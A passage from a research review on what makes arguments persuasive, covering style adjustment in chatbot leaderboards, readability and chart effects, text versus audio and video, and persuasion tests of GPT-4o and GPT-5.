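| Adjustment | A's remaining lead in strength | A's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 60% |
| Length | 0.156 | 54% |
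| Length and formatting | 0.082 | 52% |

In the real ranking, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking of newer models. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

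In May 2026, Arena extended this kind of regression to account for an answer's position, a presentation cue unrelated to its content. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a term to correct for voters' bias towards the answer on the left in some of its comparisons.

### Why the coefficients are not causal effects

An answer to a maths problem that works through each step will be longer than one that only states a result, and more likely to be right. If voters prefer it because it is right, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length, and so penalise models that explain their work. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. The bias could also go the other way. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, for example, the coefficient for length would understate how much voters like long answers.

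Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length wouldn't fully separate style from substance. A longer answer may be better because it contains a useful warning or example, and adjusting for length can also remove credit for that content.

Scale AI found that slower answers won more votes. It suggests users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. For instance, slower models may simply give better answers.

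*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to tone. A language model labelled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the full regression, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length. Very positive answers may have won partly because they were longer or came from stronger models.

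Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers suspect this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. If so, the request influences both the tone of the answer and the vote, and the result is weak evidence of how people react to rudeness they didn't ask for.

These votes give companies a reason to train models to write in the style voters like. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell after the adjustment for style and tone. Arena said in a statement that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Hosking and colleagues had earlier found that Llama 2, which Meta trained using human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence because the models' training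 also differed in other ways.

Arena votes show which answers users prefer, mostly for requests that don't involve persuasion. Someone may like bullet points in printer instructions but find them cold in an argument about road deaths. Voters also see two answers side by side, which makes formatting differences stand out, while someone reading a single argument has no plainer version to compare it with.

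Preferences for formatting are therefore better evidence of perceived argument quality than of attitude change. Measuring the effect on attitudes would take an experiment that randomly adds headings, bold text and lists to the same argument.

### What text analysis finds in AI arguments

Researchers have also looked for features that distinguish AI-written arguments from human ones. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, analysed the arguments by Claude 3 Opus and by people from Anthropic's experiment. One measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the level of US schooling needed to understand a text:

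grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

On the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, a text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, and one with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 12. Perplexity measures how varied the vocabulary is. A text that used 100 different words equally often would have a perplexity of 100.

Claude's arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary than the human ones and used more moral language, about both virtues such as fairness and wrongs such as betrayal. The two sets did not differ significantly in how positive or negative their wording was.

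Earlier research generally found that easier texts persuade better, but here the two sets of arguments were about equally persuasive, even though Claude's were harder to read. Carrasco-Farré suggests that the extra effort may keep readers engaged. The similar results don't show whether that happened, because difficult wording could have helped, made no difference, or done harm that stronger evidence made up for.

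The moral language is not a convincing explanation either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, AI instructed to appeal to moral values was less persuasive than AI given the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values isn't quite the same as using moral words, but the study tested what happens when a persuader changes strategy, which the text analysis did not.

Claude's style also depended on Anthropic's four prompts. The sample is smaller than it looks because the 672 responses to Claude's arguments cover only about 224 different texts.

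In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) looked at how ChatGPT organises an argument. They had 62 master's students in Rome ask it for an essay on either using robots to care for elderly people or the effect of a four-day week on productivity. The essays on robots mostly followed the same six-paragraph plan, with an introduction, four paragraphs of argument and a conclusion that repeated the thesis. Most opened with a clause such as "As populations age worldwide".

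The introduction to one ChatGPT essay mentioned ethical concerns in a clause beginning with "While" and then dismissed them in the same sentence. This is a common way to make a thesis sound balanced, but it may remind readers of an objection. After reading their essays, students often acknowledged the benefits that ChatGPT described, but their ethical concerns persisted or grew. Raffini and colleagues didn't give another group essays with a different structure, so they can't tell whether the structure caused these reactions.

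*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of different kinds of appeal in live debates. The 266 participants either debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o or read a statement opposing their view. On a five-point scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points after a standard debate and 0.75 after the statement, but the difference was not significant. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who moved further from the AI's position.

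The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to label the strategy in each message and identify changes in people's stance. They examined GPT-4o's messages to the 73 debaters whose opinions had changed by the end. Logical appeals came just before a change of stance 50% of the time, and participants rated 34% of them persuasive. Participants rated 50% of messages built around personal stories persuasive, the highest share for any strategy. In the researchers' example, GPT-4o used the participant's own experience. Questions that asked people to consider real organisations or sources came just before a change of stance 83% of the time.

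None of this shows that a strategy caused people to change their minds. The analysis leaves out debaters whose opinions stayed the same, so it doesn't show how often each strategy failed. The AI may also have asked about organisations mainly when someone was already open to a compromise. GPT-4.1's strategy labels add further uncertainty, as they scored only 73% when a researcher reviewed a sample.

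The ratings for personal stories are especially weak evidence of persuasion. Jiang and colleagues describe a participant who rated a reply containing a personal story as persuasive, then held their original view more firmly. Hackenburg and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they randomly assigned the models' instructions and measured people's attitudes. They found that asking models for facts worked better than asking for storytelling.

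## Charts, pictures and page design

The argument for a 30 km/h limit could appear beside a photograph of a quiet street. The photograph contains no evidence about road deaths, so if it makes readers agree more, that is purely an effect of presentation. The effect of a chart is harder to classify, even when the chart only repeats figures from the text. Readers may agree more because the chart helps them understand the figures or because it looks scientific.

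O'Keefe and Hoeken found that adding visuals to text had an average effect close to zero, but their prediction interval was wide enough that particular kinds of picture could help or harm noticeably. Several well-known experiments claimed to find kinds that help, but most of those claims have since weakened.

### Charts that repeat the text

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, argued that even a trivial graph makes a medical claim more convincing. Tal describes their experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first experiment, 61 people read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. About 97% of the people who saw the chart said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who didn't. The chart group also rated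 the drug as more effective, at 6.83 against 6.12 on a nine-point scale. The p-value of .04 for this difference in ratings implies a confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.4 points, so the true effect could have been tiny.

A second experiment, with 56 students, found a larger gap of 1.1 points. The chart had more effect on students who said they believed in science. Students with and without the chart recalled how much the drug reduced illness about equally well, so Tal concluded that the chart didn't work by improving their understanding. In a third experiment, 57 shoppers judged how long an anti-inflammatory drug would last. Those who saw its chemical formula said about six hours and the rest said about four, a difference that was only just significant. A formula is a purer cue than a chart because most people can't use it to work out how long a drug lasts.

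In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) doubted that the recall question measured understanding, because the students answered it about half an hour later and the correct answer, 20%, was the only round number in the text. The sample was also too small to show that the chart made no difference. They calculated that the chart could have changed the share of correct answers by anything from −17 to +30 percentage points.

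They repeated the two chart experiments with a better test. After people had judged the drug, they imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without it, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. If the drug cuts colds from 87% to 47%, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. Dragicevic and Jansen turned each answer into a probability, p, and compared it with the true one, q:

error = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) |

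Here q is 47/87, or 0.54. An answer of 11 gives an error of 0.04, and an answer of 5 gives 1.26. The logarithms make the measure more sensitive near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can matter a lot. The last column of the table divides the average error with the chart by the average error without it, so a number below 1 means the chart helped.

| Replication | Participants | Colds without and with the drug | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error with the chart ÷ error without it (95% confidence interval) |
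|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | 87%, 47% | None detected | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, international | 83%, 63% | None detected | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, international | 83%, 63% | None detected | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160, from the US | 83%, 63% | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

Across all 623 participants, the chart probably improved understanding a little and very likely made people less convinced. The improvement may come mostly from the first replication, where the text spelled out numbers as words ("eighty seven") and only the chart showed digits. In the other three replications, people without a chart saw an extra line with the numbers in digits.

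It is unclear why the chart reduced belief in the fourth replication. It didn't measurably change how well those participants understood the figures, so they can't simply have realised that the drug was weaker than it sounded. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that a bar labelled "Control" reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and needed caution. They contacted ten sceptical participants who had seen the chart, but only three replied, and none mentioned it. Tal's explanation predicts that charts work better on people who believe in science, but the fourth replication found no sign of this either.

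The text-only group in Tal and Wansink's second experiment rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 out of 9, while the equivalent group in the replication rated theirs at 6.5. Something about the original setting may have made readers more doubtful, and a chart might help only when readers are doubtful. Tal and Wansink didn't describe their instructions in enough detail for anyone to recreate that setting exactly.

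Wansink's record is another reason for caution, though a weaker one than the failed replications. Cornell found in 2018 that he had committed scientific misconduct, and journals have retracted many of his papers. The chart paper was not among them as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors, but it can't show that the effect appears in new participants. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed replication and mentions no retraction.

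### Charts that add or emphasise evidence

Charts do better in some studies where they present substantial statistical evidence. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023) cites an experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which statistical evidence changed attitudes more among people without strong existing views, and charts persuaded those people better than tables did. Dragicevic and Jansen report that tables did better among people who started out opposed. In their own fourth replication, the chart similarly did relatively worse among people who doubted that a company could develop such a drug.

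Pandey and colleagues say they don't know whether charts persuade people better than tables because of the information or because of how they look. Readers may take different information from a chart and a table that contain the same numbers. Dragicevic and Jansen describe an earlier experiment in which people compared two quantities about as accurately from a table as from a bar chart, but more quickly from the chart. Someone skimming the speed-limit argument might therefore notice a difference in survival rates in a bar chart that she would have missed in a table, and so be persuaded by the evidence rather than by the chart's appearance.

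The choice of what to plot also matters. In a reply to Tal in The Jury Expert, a commentator on courtroom graphics redraws his chart to show the people who stayed healthy. Without the drug 13% avoided a cold, and with it 53% did, so the commentator can say "300% healthier" instead of "40% less sick". Both charts are accurate, but the bar for the drug group is about half as tall as the other bar in Tal's chart and four times as tall in the redrawn one. Comparing the two charts would test the effect of emphasis rather than decoration.

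*The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with charts, cites a study in which linking passages of an article to its charts made the article seem more credible. The links also made readers better at detecting misinformation, so a design can increase trust without making people easier to fool.

### Brain scans

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reports three experiments in which people read articles summarising neuroscience research. Readers rated the scientific reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph, a topographical map of brain activation or no picture. Almost 400 students took part, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*. The experiments measured how good readers thought the argument was, for example by asking whether the reasoning made sense, but did not measure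 whether their attitudes changed.

Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on this finding. When their attempts failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and combined the results with the original data. *On the (non) persuasive power of a brain image* reports that they found little or no effect of the brain image. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) raises the possibility in its title that people had got used to such pictures, which would allow both results to be right. But the replications had about five times as many participants, so a simpler explanation is that the original experiments overestimated the effect.

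Even a real effect would have been hard to interpret, because a scan in an article about brain activity can show where the activity occurred and so may be partly evidence. An irrelevant scan, such as one beside an argument about speed limits, would better test whether scientific-looking pictures impress people.

Writing about the brain may persuade people more than pictures of it. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones just restated the finding. The neuroscience made explanations more satisfying, though only the bad ones, according to The Jury Expert. Michael and colleagues also point to a mock trial in which written evidence from brain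 scans led to more guilty verdicts.

Such sentences make claims that a reader may accept as reasons, so they aren't purely presentation cues. They are still relevant to AI-written arguments because a language model can easily add technical-sounding explanations to a weak case.

### Photographs and legible type

In 2012 Newman and colleagues tested photographs that were much closer to pure decoration. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes how they showed people trivia statements, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some statements came with a photograph of their subject, such as macadamia nuts. The photograph gave no clue to whether the statement was true, but people more often judged a statement true when it came with one, an effect researchers call "truthiness".

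The proposed explanation is that a photograph makes a statement easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ease is often a reasonable sign, because claims that fit what someone already knows tend to be both easier to take in and more likely to be true. People go wrong when the ease comes from the photograph and they attribute it to the claim.

Researchers have replicated the truthiness effect several times, but it isn't dependable. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* found no effect of pictures in its experiments, although credible sources and repetition both made statements seem truer. The effect may also be unusually easy to produce with trivia, because people who know nothing about macadamia nuts have little else to go on. A photograph might make an unfamiliar claim in the speed-limit argument seem more plausible without making a driver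 more willing to accept the delay.

Legible text may work in a similar way. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background, and people were more likely to judge the easier ones true. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports that several later studies found the same, and it tests one explanation, that the effect depends on surprise. On this account, a clear statement feels unexpectedly easy after several that are hard to read, and people attribute the ease to its being true. If that is right, legibility should do little to make an argument seem true when the whole argument is printed in the same clear type.

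Colour contrast also seems to influence judgements of truth less than repetition does. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to* (2015), people learned to associate ease with falsehood instead of truth more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from having seen a statement before. Perhaps people have less experience of legible statements being true than of familiar ones, and so give up the usual association between ease and truth more easily.

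Legibility is unlikely to explain differences in how people judge AI-written and human-written arguments in experiments that show both in the same typeface. It could matter outside those experiments, for example if an AI system produces a clean page and a person posts a photograph of a handwritten notice. But the two would also differ in how professional they look and in their use of headings and lists, which style control tries to adjust for.

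### AI-generated adverts against vaping

*Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (Leung, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 AI-generated vaping awareness adverts with 25 existing ones from health agencies, including the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's Claude 3 wrote the text of the AI adverts, and Midjourney, an image generator, made the pictures. The 614 participants, aged 16 to 25 and living in Australia, each rated all 50 adverts.

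The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the AI adverts were worse than the existing ones. They decided in advance that a gap of less than 0.5 points on a seven-point scale wouldn't matter. The data ruled out a deficit that large on all five measures: how bad an idea the adverts made vaping seem, how strongly they discouraged it, how well they grabbed attention, how useful their information was and how convincing they were. The AI adverts scored significantly higher than the existing ones on every measure except usefulness, by 0.09 to 0.18 points.

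The largest of these leads was for how convincing the adverts were, and it is equivalent to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The adverts' subject made a bigger difference. On the same question, adverts about social norms scored 0.45 points lower on the original rating scale than adverts about addiction, which is two and a half times the gap between AI and existing adverts.

People did much of the work on the AI adverts. The researchers began with 100 adverts made from single prompts, with the text laid automatically over the pictures, and showed them to focus groups totalling ten young people. They then gave the models examples, refined the results over several prompts and combined the text and pictures by hand. After interviewing nine more young people, they revised the adverts again to produce the final 25.

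The existing adverts had no comparable preparation for this audience, though Leung and colleagues don't know whether young people had helped to design them. The researchers also removed the agencies' logos, and those logos may have added to the adverts' credibility. The trial shows that a small team using AI and advice from its audience can produce adverts that young people rate as highly as those of major health agencies. Because the adverts also differed in their wording and claims, the trial couldn't isolate the effect of the AI-generated pictures.

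The study also can't show whether the adverts changed anyone's mind. Two of the questions were about an advert's effect on the viewer, but the answers were still ratings, and there was no control group. Everybody saw all 50 adverts, so a later survey of their vaping couldn't have separated the effects of the two sets either.

Ratings may be more useful for vaping adverts than O'Keefe's 58% suggests. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a randomised study by Ma and colleagues in which vaping-prevention adverts that people found more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. But a gap of 0.18 points is a poor basis for predicting which set would prevent more vaping.

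To measure the effect of a picture, researchers could give everyone the same text, randomly add an AI-generated picture, a photograph from an existing campaign or no image, and then measure attitudes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* left images out of its adverts so that participants would focus on the text. This makes the effect of the wording clearer, but many adverts on social media have pictures.

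## The same argument as text, audio or video

When a woman in a doctor's coat presents the speed-limit argument on video, viewers can see and hear her, but they can't go back to the survival rates as easily as readers can. The medium could therefore change what people understand, how much the speaker influences them, and whether they believe the material is genuine. In their textbook review *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, Stiff and Mongeau (2016) conclude that no medium is more persuasive overall, and that the best choice depends on the speaker and the difficulty of the message.

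### Difficult messages and easy ones

Psychologists have compared spoken and written persuasion since the 1930s. Reviewers generally concluded that speech works better, but in her master's thesis, *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) found the evidence weaker than they implied. In a 1934 experiment, students' attitudes to topics such as war and birth control shifted most after a live speech, less after the same speech over a loudspeaker and least after a printed copy, but none of the average shifts was statistically significant. In a 1952 study of attitudes to minority groups, people understood more when they read a message but changed their opinions more when they listened to it, though the difference in opinion change was of borderline significance.

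The psychologist William McGuire had suggested how both halves of that result could be true. A message has to get through two steps, which he called reception and yielding. In the simplest version,

chance of persuasion = chance of taking the argument in × chance of accepting it once taken in

Chaiken expected writing to help people understand an argument, and a voice to help them accept it, especially when they could also see the speaker's face. Suppose 90% of people understand an easy argument in any medium, and that 30% of the readers who understand it accept it, compared with 40% of the viewers. Text then persuades 27% of its audience and video 36%. If only 85% of readers and 50% of viewers understand a harder argument, and the acceptance rates stay the same, text persuades about 26% and video 20%.

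To test this, Chaiken told students at the University of Massachusetts that they were helping to evaluate a law school's training programme. The students read about a dispute over a company's failure to pay a Christmas bonus, then got the company's case, presented by an actor playing a law student, as a transcript, a tape recording or a videotape. The case had an easy and a difficult version, each about 955 words long with the same three arguments, and every student had about seven minutes with it. Sentences averaged 20 words in the easy version and 30 in the difficult one, which also used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" instead of "wage increase".

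Chaiken compared the answers of 252 students who got a version of the case with those of 47 who read only the background. The table gives the average change in opinion towards the company's side on a 15-point scale.

| Version | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Video did best with the easy message and text with the difficult one. The interaction between medium and difficulty was significant (p < .001), but neither video's lead over text on the easy message nor text's lead on the difficult one met the strict threshold Chaiken used for comparing pairs of groups (p < .01). Chaiken and her supervisor, Alice Eagly, published an article on the same design in 1976, and Stiff and Mongeau cite that version.

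The evidence for McGuire's two steps is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. Readers did recall more of the three arguments, averaging 2.37, compared with 1.98 for listeners and 1.92 for viewers. The theory also predicts that this advantage grows when the message is difficult. Students' reports of how hard they found the message fit this prediction, but the readers' advantage was not significantly larger for the difficult message on any of the three memory tests. Chaiken found little direct evidence that people yielded more to audio or video than to text.

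The two steps also can't easily explain why the difficult text changed readers' opinions more than the easy text did (4.73 against 2.94), because readers understood both about equally well. Perhaps formal language made the law student sound more like a lawyer. The difference between the texts may also be due to chance, since it too fell short of the strict threshold. Irritation may also explain the results with the recordings. Students found the difficult recordings less pleasant than the other versions, and students who found the experience less pleasant changed their opinions less.

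The students who read the argument also had time to reread parts of it. At 240 words a minute, 955 words take about four minutes, which left them three more. The other groups could not rewind. A viewer today who pauses a clip, replays it or turns on captions might lose less than Chaiken's students did.

### Likeable speakers

In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly gave students a persuasive message from either a likeable or an unlikeable speaker, in print, on audiotape or on videotape. Skalski and Tamborini described the procedure in *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (2005) and adapted it for their own experiment. The message was about 700 words long and contained five arguments. In their version, the speaker was an administrator who had recently moved to a new university, and students first read an interview in which he either praised or criticised it.

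The likeable speaker was more persuasive on audio and video than in print, and the unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly proposed that a voice or a face keeps the speaker in the audience's mind, so people rely more on what they think of him and less on what he says, which Chaiken's theory calls heuristic processing. But the experiment did not measure how much attention people paid to the speaker, so it is stronger evidence for the effect than for this explanation.

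Stiff and Mongeau summarise the same experiment differently. They report that audio had the same effect as print, and that only video helped the likeable speaker and hurt the unlikeable one. The difference matters for AI because it bears on whether a synthetic voice is enough to make people judge an argument by its speaker, or whether they need to see a face. Skalski and Tamborini's account is probably more reliable, since they followed the original procedure closely.

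Experiments by Worchel, Andreoli and Eason in the 1970s had similarly found that live and video presentations drew more attention to the speaker than writing did, which helped speakers people trusted and hurt those they didn't. Stiff and Mongeau also cite a 2008 study by Braverman in which informational messages worked better in writing and personal testimonials worked better as audio. This fits both of Chaiken's ideas, because readers have time to think about the information and listeners can hear the emotion in a testimonial.

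Medium can also change how much the wording matters. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* compared powerful with powerless language in print, audio and audiovisual form. The medium changed how the language affected people's attitudes to the speaker's recommendation, but not how it affected their ratings of the speaker. If recordings worked only by making people think more about the speaker, we might expect the medium to change the language's effect on those ratings too.

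### The Kennedy–Nixon debate

The best-known story about medium and persuasion is about the first televised US presidential debate, in September 1960. Television viewers supposedly thought John F. Kennedy had won, while radio listeners preferred Richard Nixon. Even if the two audiences did disagree, people chose whether to watch or listen, so the audiences may have differed politically before the debate.

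Druckman (2003), in *The Power of Television Images*, removed this problem by randomly assigning people to watch the debate or only hear it. Viewers were more likely than listeners to say that Kennedy had won. They also based their judgments of the candidates more on impressions of personality, as Chaiken and Eagly's explanation predicts. But viewers also learned more from the debate, so the pictures didn't simply distract them from its content. In Chaiken's experiment, viewers remembered no more than listeners.

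Both groups in Druckman's experiment heard the same words, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding pictures to sound. But it used only one pair of debaters, and a different pair might have produced the opposite effect. Also, saying who won a debate is a judgment of performance, so a Nixon supporter could say Kennedy won without agreeing with any of his positions.

### Political videos and their transcripts

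Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) compared video with text across many more messages in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, using two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes the experiments in detail.

The first experiment used 48 political adverts from an archive. For each of several adverts, participants either watched the video, read a transcript or got no information. They said whether the message seemed believable, whether they agreed with its main point, how important the subject was to them and whether they wanted more information. The second experiment followed the same format with 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. Because the two experiments used 72 messages in all, their results depend much less on any one speaker or script than Chaiken's or Druckman's do.

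People were modestly more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. Video also had a larger effect than text on attitudes and intended behaviour, but the difference was only a third as large. The researchers did not observe what participants went on to do. The pattern was similar for political and non-political messages about Covid-19, and did not differ significantly by age, party or political knowledge.

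Video's advantage over text may be "minimal", the word in the paper's title, only in absolute terms. MIT News reports that the gap between video and text was about as large as the gap between text and no message, and takes this as a further sign that video adds little. But if this comparison is about attitudes, video had roughly twice the total effect of text. If reading a transcript raised agreement by 2 points on a 0–100 scale, for example, watching the advert would raise it by 4. The difference is small because political adverts don't move people far in either form, but a campaign would still be glad to double the effect of its message.

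The transcripts also differ from text written to persuade readers, because the adverts' makers wrote the words for a narrator to speak over pictures. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reading a video's script instead of watching the video. A well-written leaflet might do better against a video than these transcripts did.

### Why more belief brings little persuasion

David Rand, one of the researchers, illustrates the difference with an advert for a stain remover. Viewers who see a stain disappear from a shirt may be sure that the demonstration was real and still not want to buy the product.

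A film of a crash test may convince a driver that a car hits a dummy much harder at 50 km/h than at 30 without answering her objection that a lower speed limit causes delays. Her view of the lower limit changes only to the extent that it depended on how much harder the faster car hits.

Video can increase belief in the evidence much more than it increases agreement with the argument. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people who believe the crash test is real end up 10 points more favourable to the lower limit than people who doubt it. If showing the test on video instead of describing it raises the share of believers from 60% to 70%, average agreement rises by 1 point, a tenth of the 10-point difference.

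Chaiken and Eagly's experiment suggests another reason for the small average effect. If video helps likeable speakers and hurts unlikeable ones, the two effects could partly cancel out across dozens of adverts. Splitting the audience by party or age might not reveal this, because the same viewer may like the speaker in one advert and dislike the one in another. Wittenberg and colleagues would need to compare the adverts by how much each viewer liked the speaker.

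Conversely, a video that people don't find credible can still change their attitudes. A viewer who realises that the doctor in a video is computer-generated may reject the clip, but she may also think that its point about survival rates is a good one whoever makes it. Wittenberg and colleagues were partly motivated by concern about deepfakes, fabricated videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. However, their participants watched existing adverts and YouTube clips, so the results can't show how people respond to fabricated footage.

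### Whether video's effects last, and who chooses to watch

Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, extends this research to eight experiments with more than 20,000 US adults and over 150 messages. In one study, which surveyed the same people twice, both video and text changed political opinions immediately, and both changes were still visible several days later. Her summary doesn't mention video's effects fading faster, as they might if people relied more on shortcuts when watching. A few days is a short test, though, given how much of the effect of AI conversations disappeared over months.

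Rand suggests that video's main advantage may be getting attention, because someone scrolling through a newsfeed may stop for a clip but skip a paragraph. In Wittenberg's data from five years of political posts on Facebook, videos attracted more interest than text-based news articles, but they also differed in topic and in who posted them. When Wittenberg let people in an experiment choose which political media to consume and share, they showed no consistent preference for video.

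A Dutch trial of an obesity-prevention programme, *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, measured participants' weight and diet as well as their opinions of the programme. People who got the video version had a lower body mass index and ate fewer calories than a control group, while people who got the text version ate fewer calories but didn't have a significantly lower body mass index. Participants also rated the video version higher. The paper concludes that video performed better, but this doesn't quite follow from separate comparisons with a control group. The effect on body mass index could have just reached significance for video and fallen just short for text, with hardly any difference between the two.

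The Dutch trial also tested whether education changed how well each version worked. The two versions' effects did not differ significantly between people with low and high levels of education. Stiff and Mongeau cite research in which less educated people remembered more news from television, and highly educated people remembered more from written reports. These results don't contradict each other, because remembering the news and losing weight are very different outcomes.

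### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o was in text and voice before releasing the model's voice mode. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI, which still tracked persuasion as a risk category at the time, rated the risk from text as just above the threshold for medium and the risk from voice as low.

In the text test, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot about political topics, and the company compared their opinions with those of people who read articles by professional writers. The AI text was not more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was in three of 12 cases.

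To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. Some listened to a recorded clip by a person or by GPT-4o, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI then measured which party people said they would prefer in a hypothetical choice. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. A week later, OpenAI put the effect at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, both close to zero. At the end of the study, participants heard clips supporting the other side, to limit any lasting influence.

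The two risk ratings don't show that GPT-4o persuades less by voice than in writing. The tests measured different outcomes and compared GPT-4o with different people, and nobody received the same argument in both forms. The voice results also combine the effects of GPT-4o's words and its delivery, so a clip could fall short of a human one because of a worse script or a worse voice.

The percentages are probably imprecise too. If OpenAI divided 3,800 people evenly among four kinds of message and a control group, each group had about 760 people. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. If a human clip moved people by 5 points and an AI clip moved them by 3.9, the AI clip would be 78% as persuasive, but the 1.1-point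 gap could easily be due to chance.

These tests are now a historical baseline, since later models have overtaken expert human persuaders in text conversations. Speech could still reduce that lead, because it removes much of the AI's advantage in how many words it can deliver. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes two minutes to say, however quickly the model generates it. Human debaters, by contrast, can speak several times faster than they type. Limiting the speed and length of an AI's text replies eliminated its lead over coached debaters, and a spoken conversation would impose similar limits.

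Some of the outside testers OpenAI hired got GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that these might be more persuasive in audio than in text, particularly if the model spoke emotively. OpenAI's persuasion tests didn't compare emotive with neutral speech.

### GPT-5 with a synthetic voice

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Participants rated how much they agreed with a claim, for example that social media are making people stupid. GPT-5 then argued against their position over four turns, and they rated the claim again.

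Most participants typed, but 24 took part in an audio version. They could speak their replies, and software transcribed these for GPT-5 and read its answers aloud. Each clip lasted at most 30 seconds, enough for about 75 words. The comparison group discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Audio participants moved significantly further towards GPT-5's position than the comparison group did (p = 0.002), as did text participants.

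This is evidence that GPT-5 can persuade people in a conversation that includes speech, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the voice, because the audio participants also saw a live transcript. Some of them may have mostly read it, in which case the experiment would have been close to another test of text. The transcript also let participants look back at anything they had missed, which Chaiken's listeners couldn't do.

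The groups were also very small. The published totals imply that the comparison group had only nine people. Moore and colleagues tested the audio group against those nine, not against the 32 people in the standard text group. Even comparing the audio and standard text groups directly would have revealed little. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference in average change between groups of 24 and 32 people would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, which is more than the effect of most AI conversations in larger experiments.

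### The comparison that would isolate the medium

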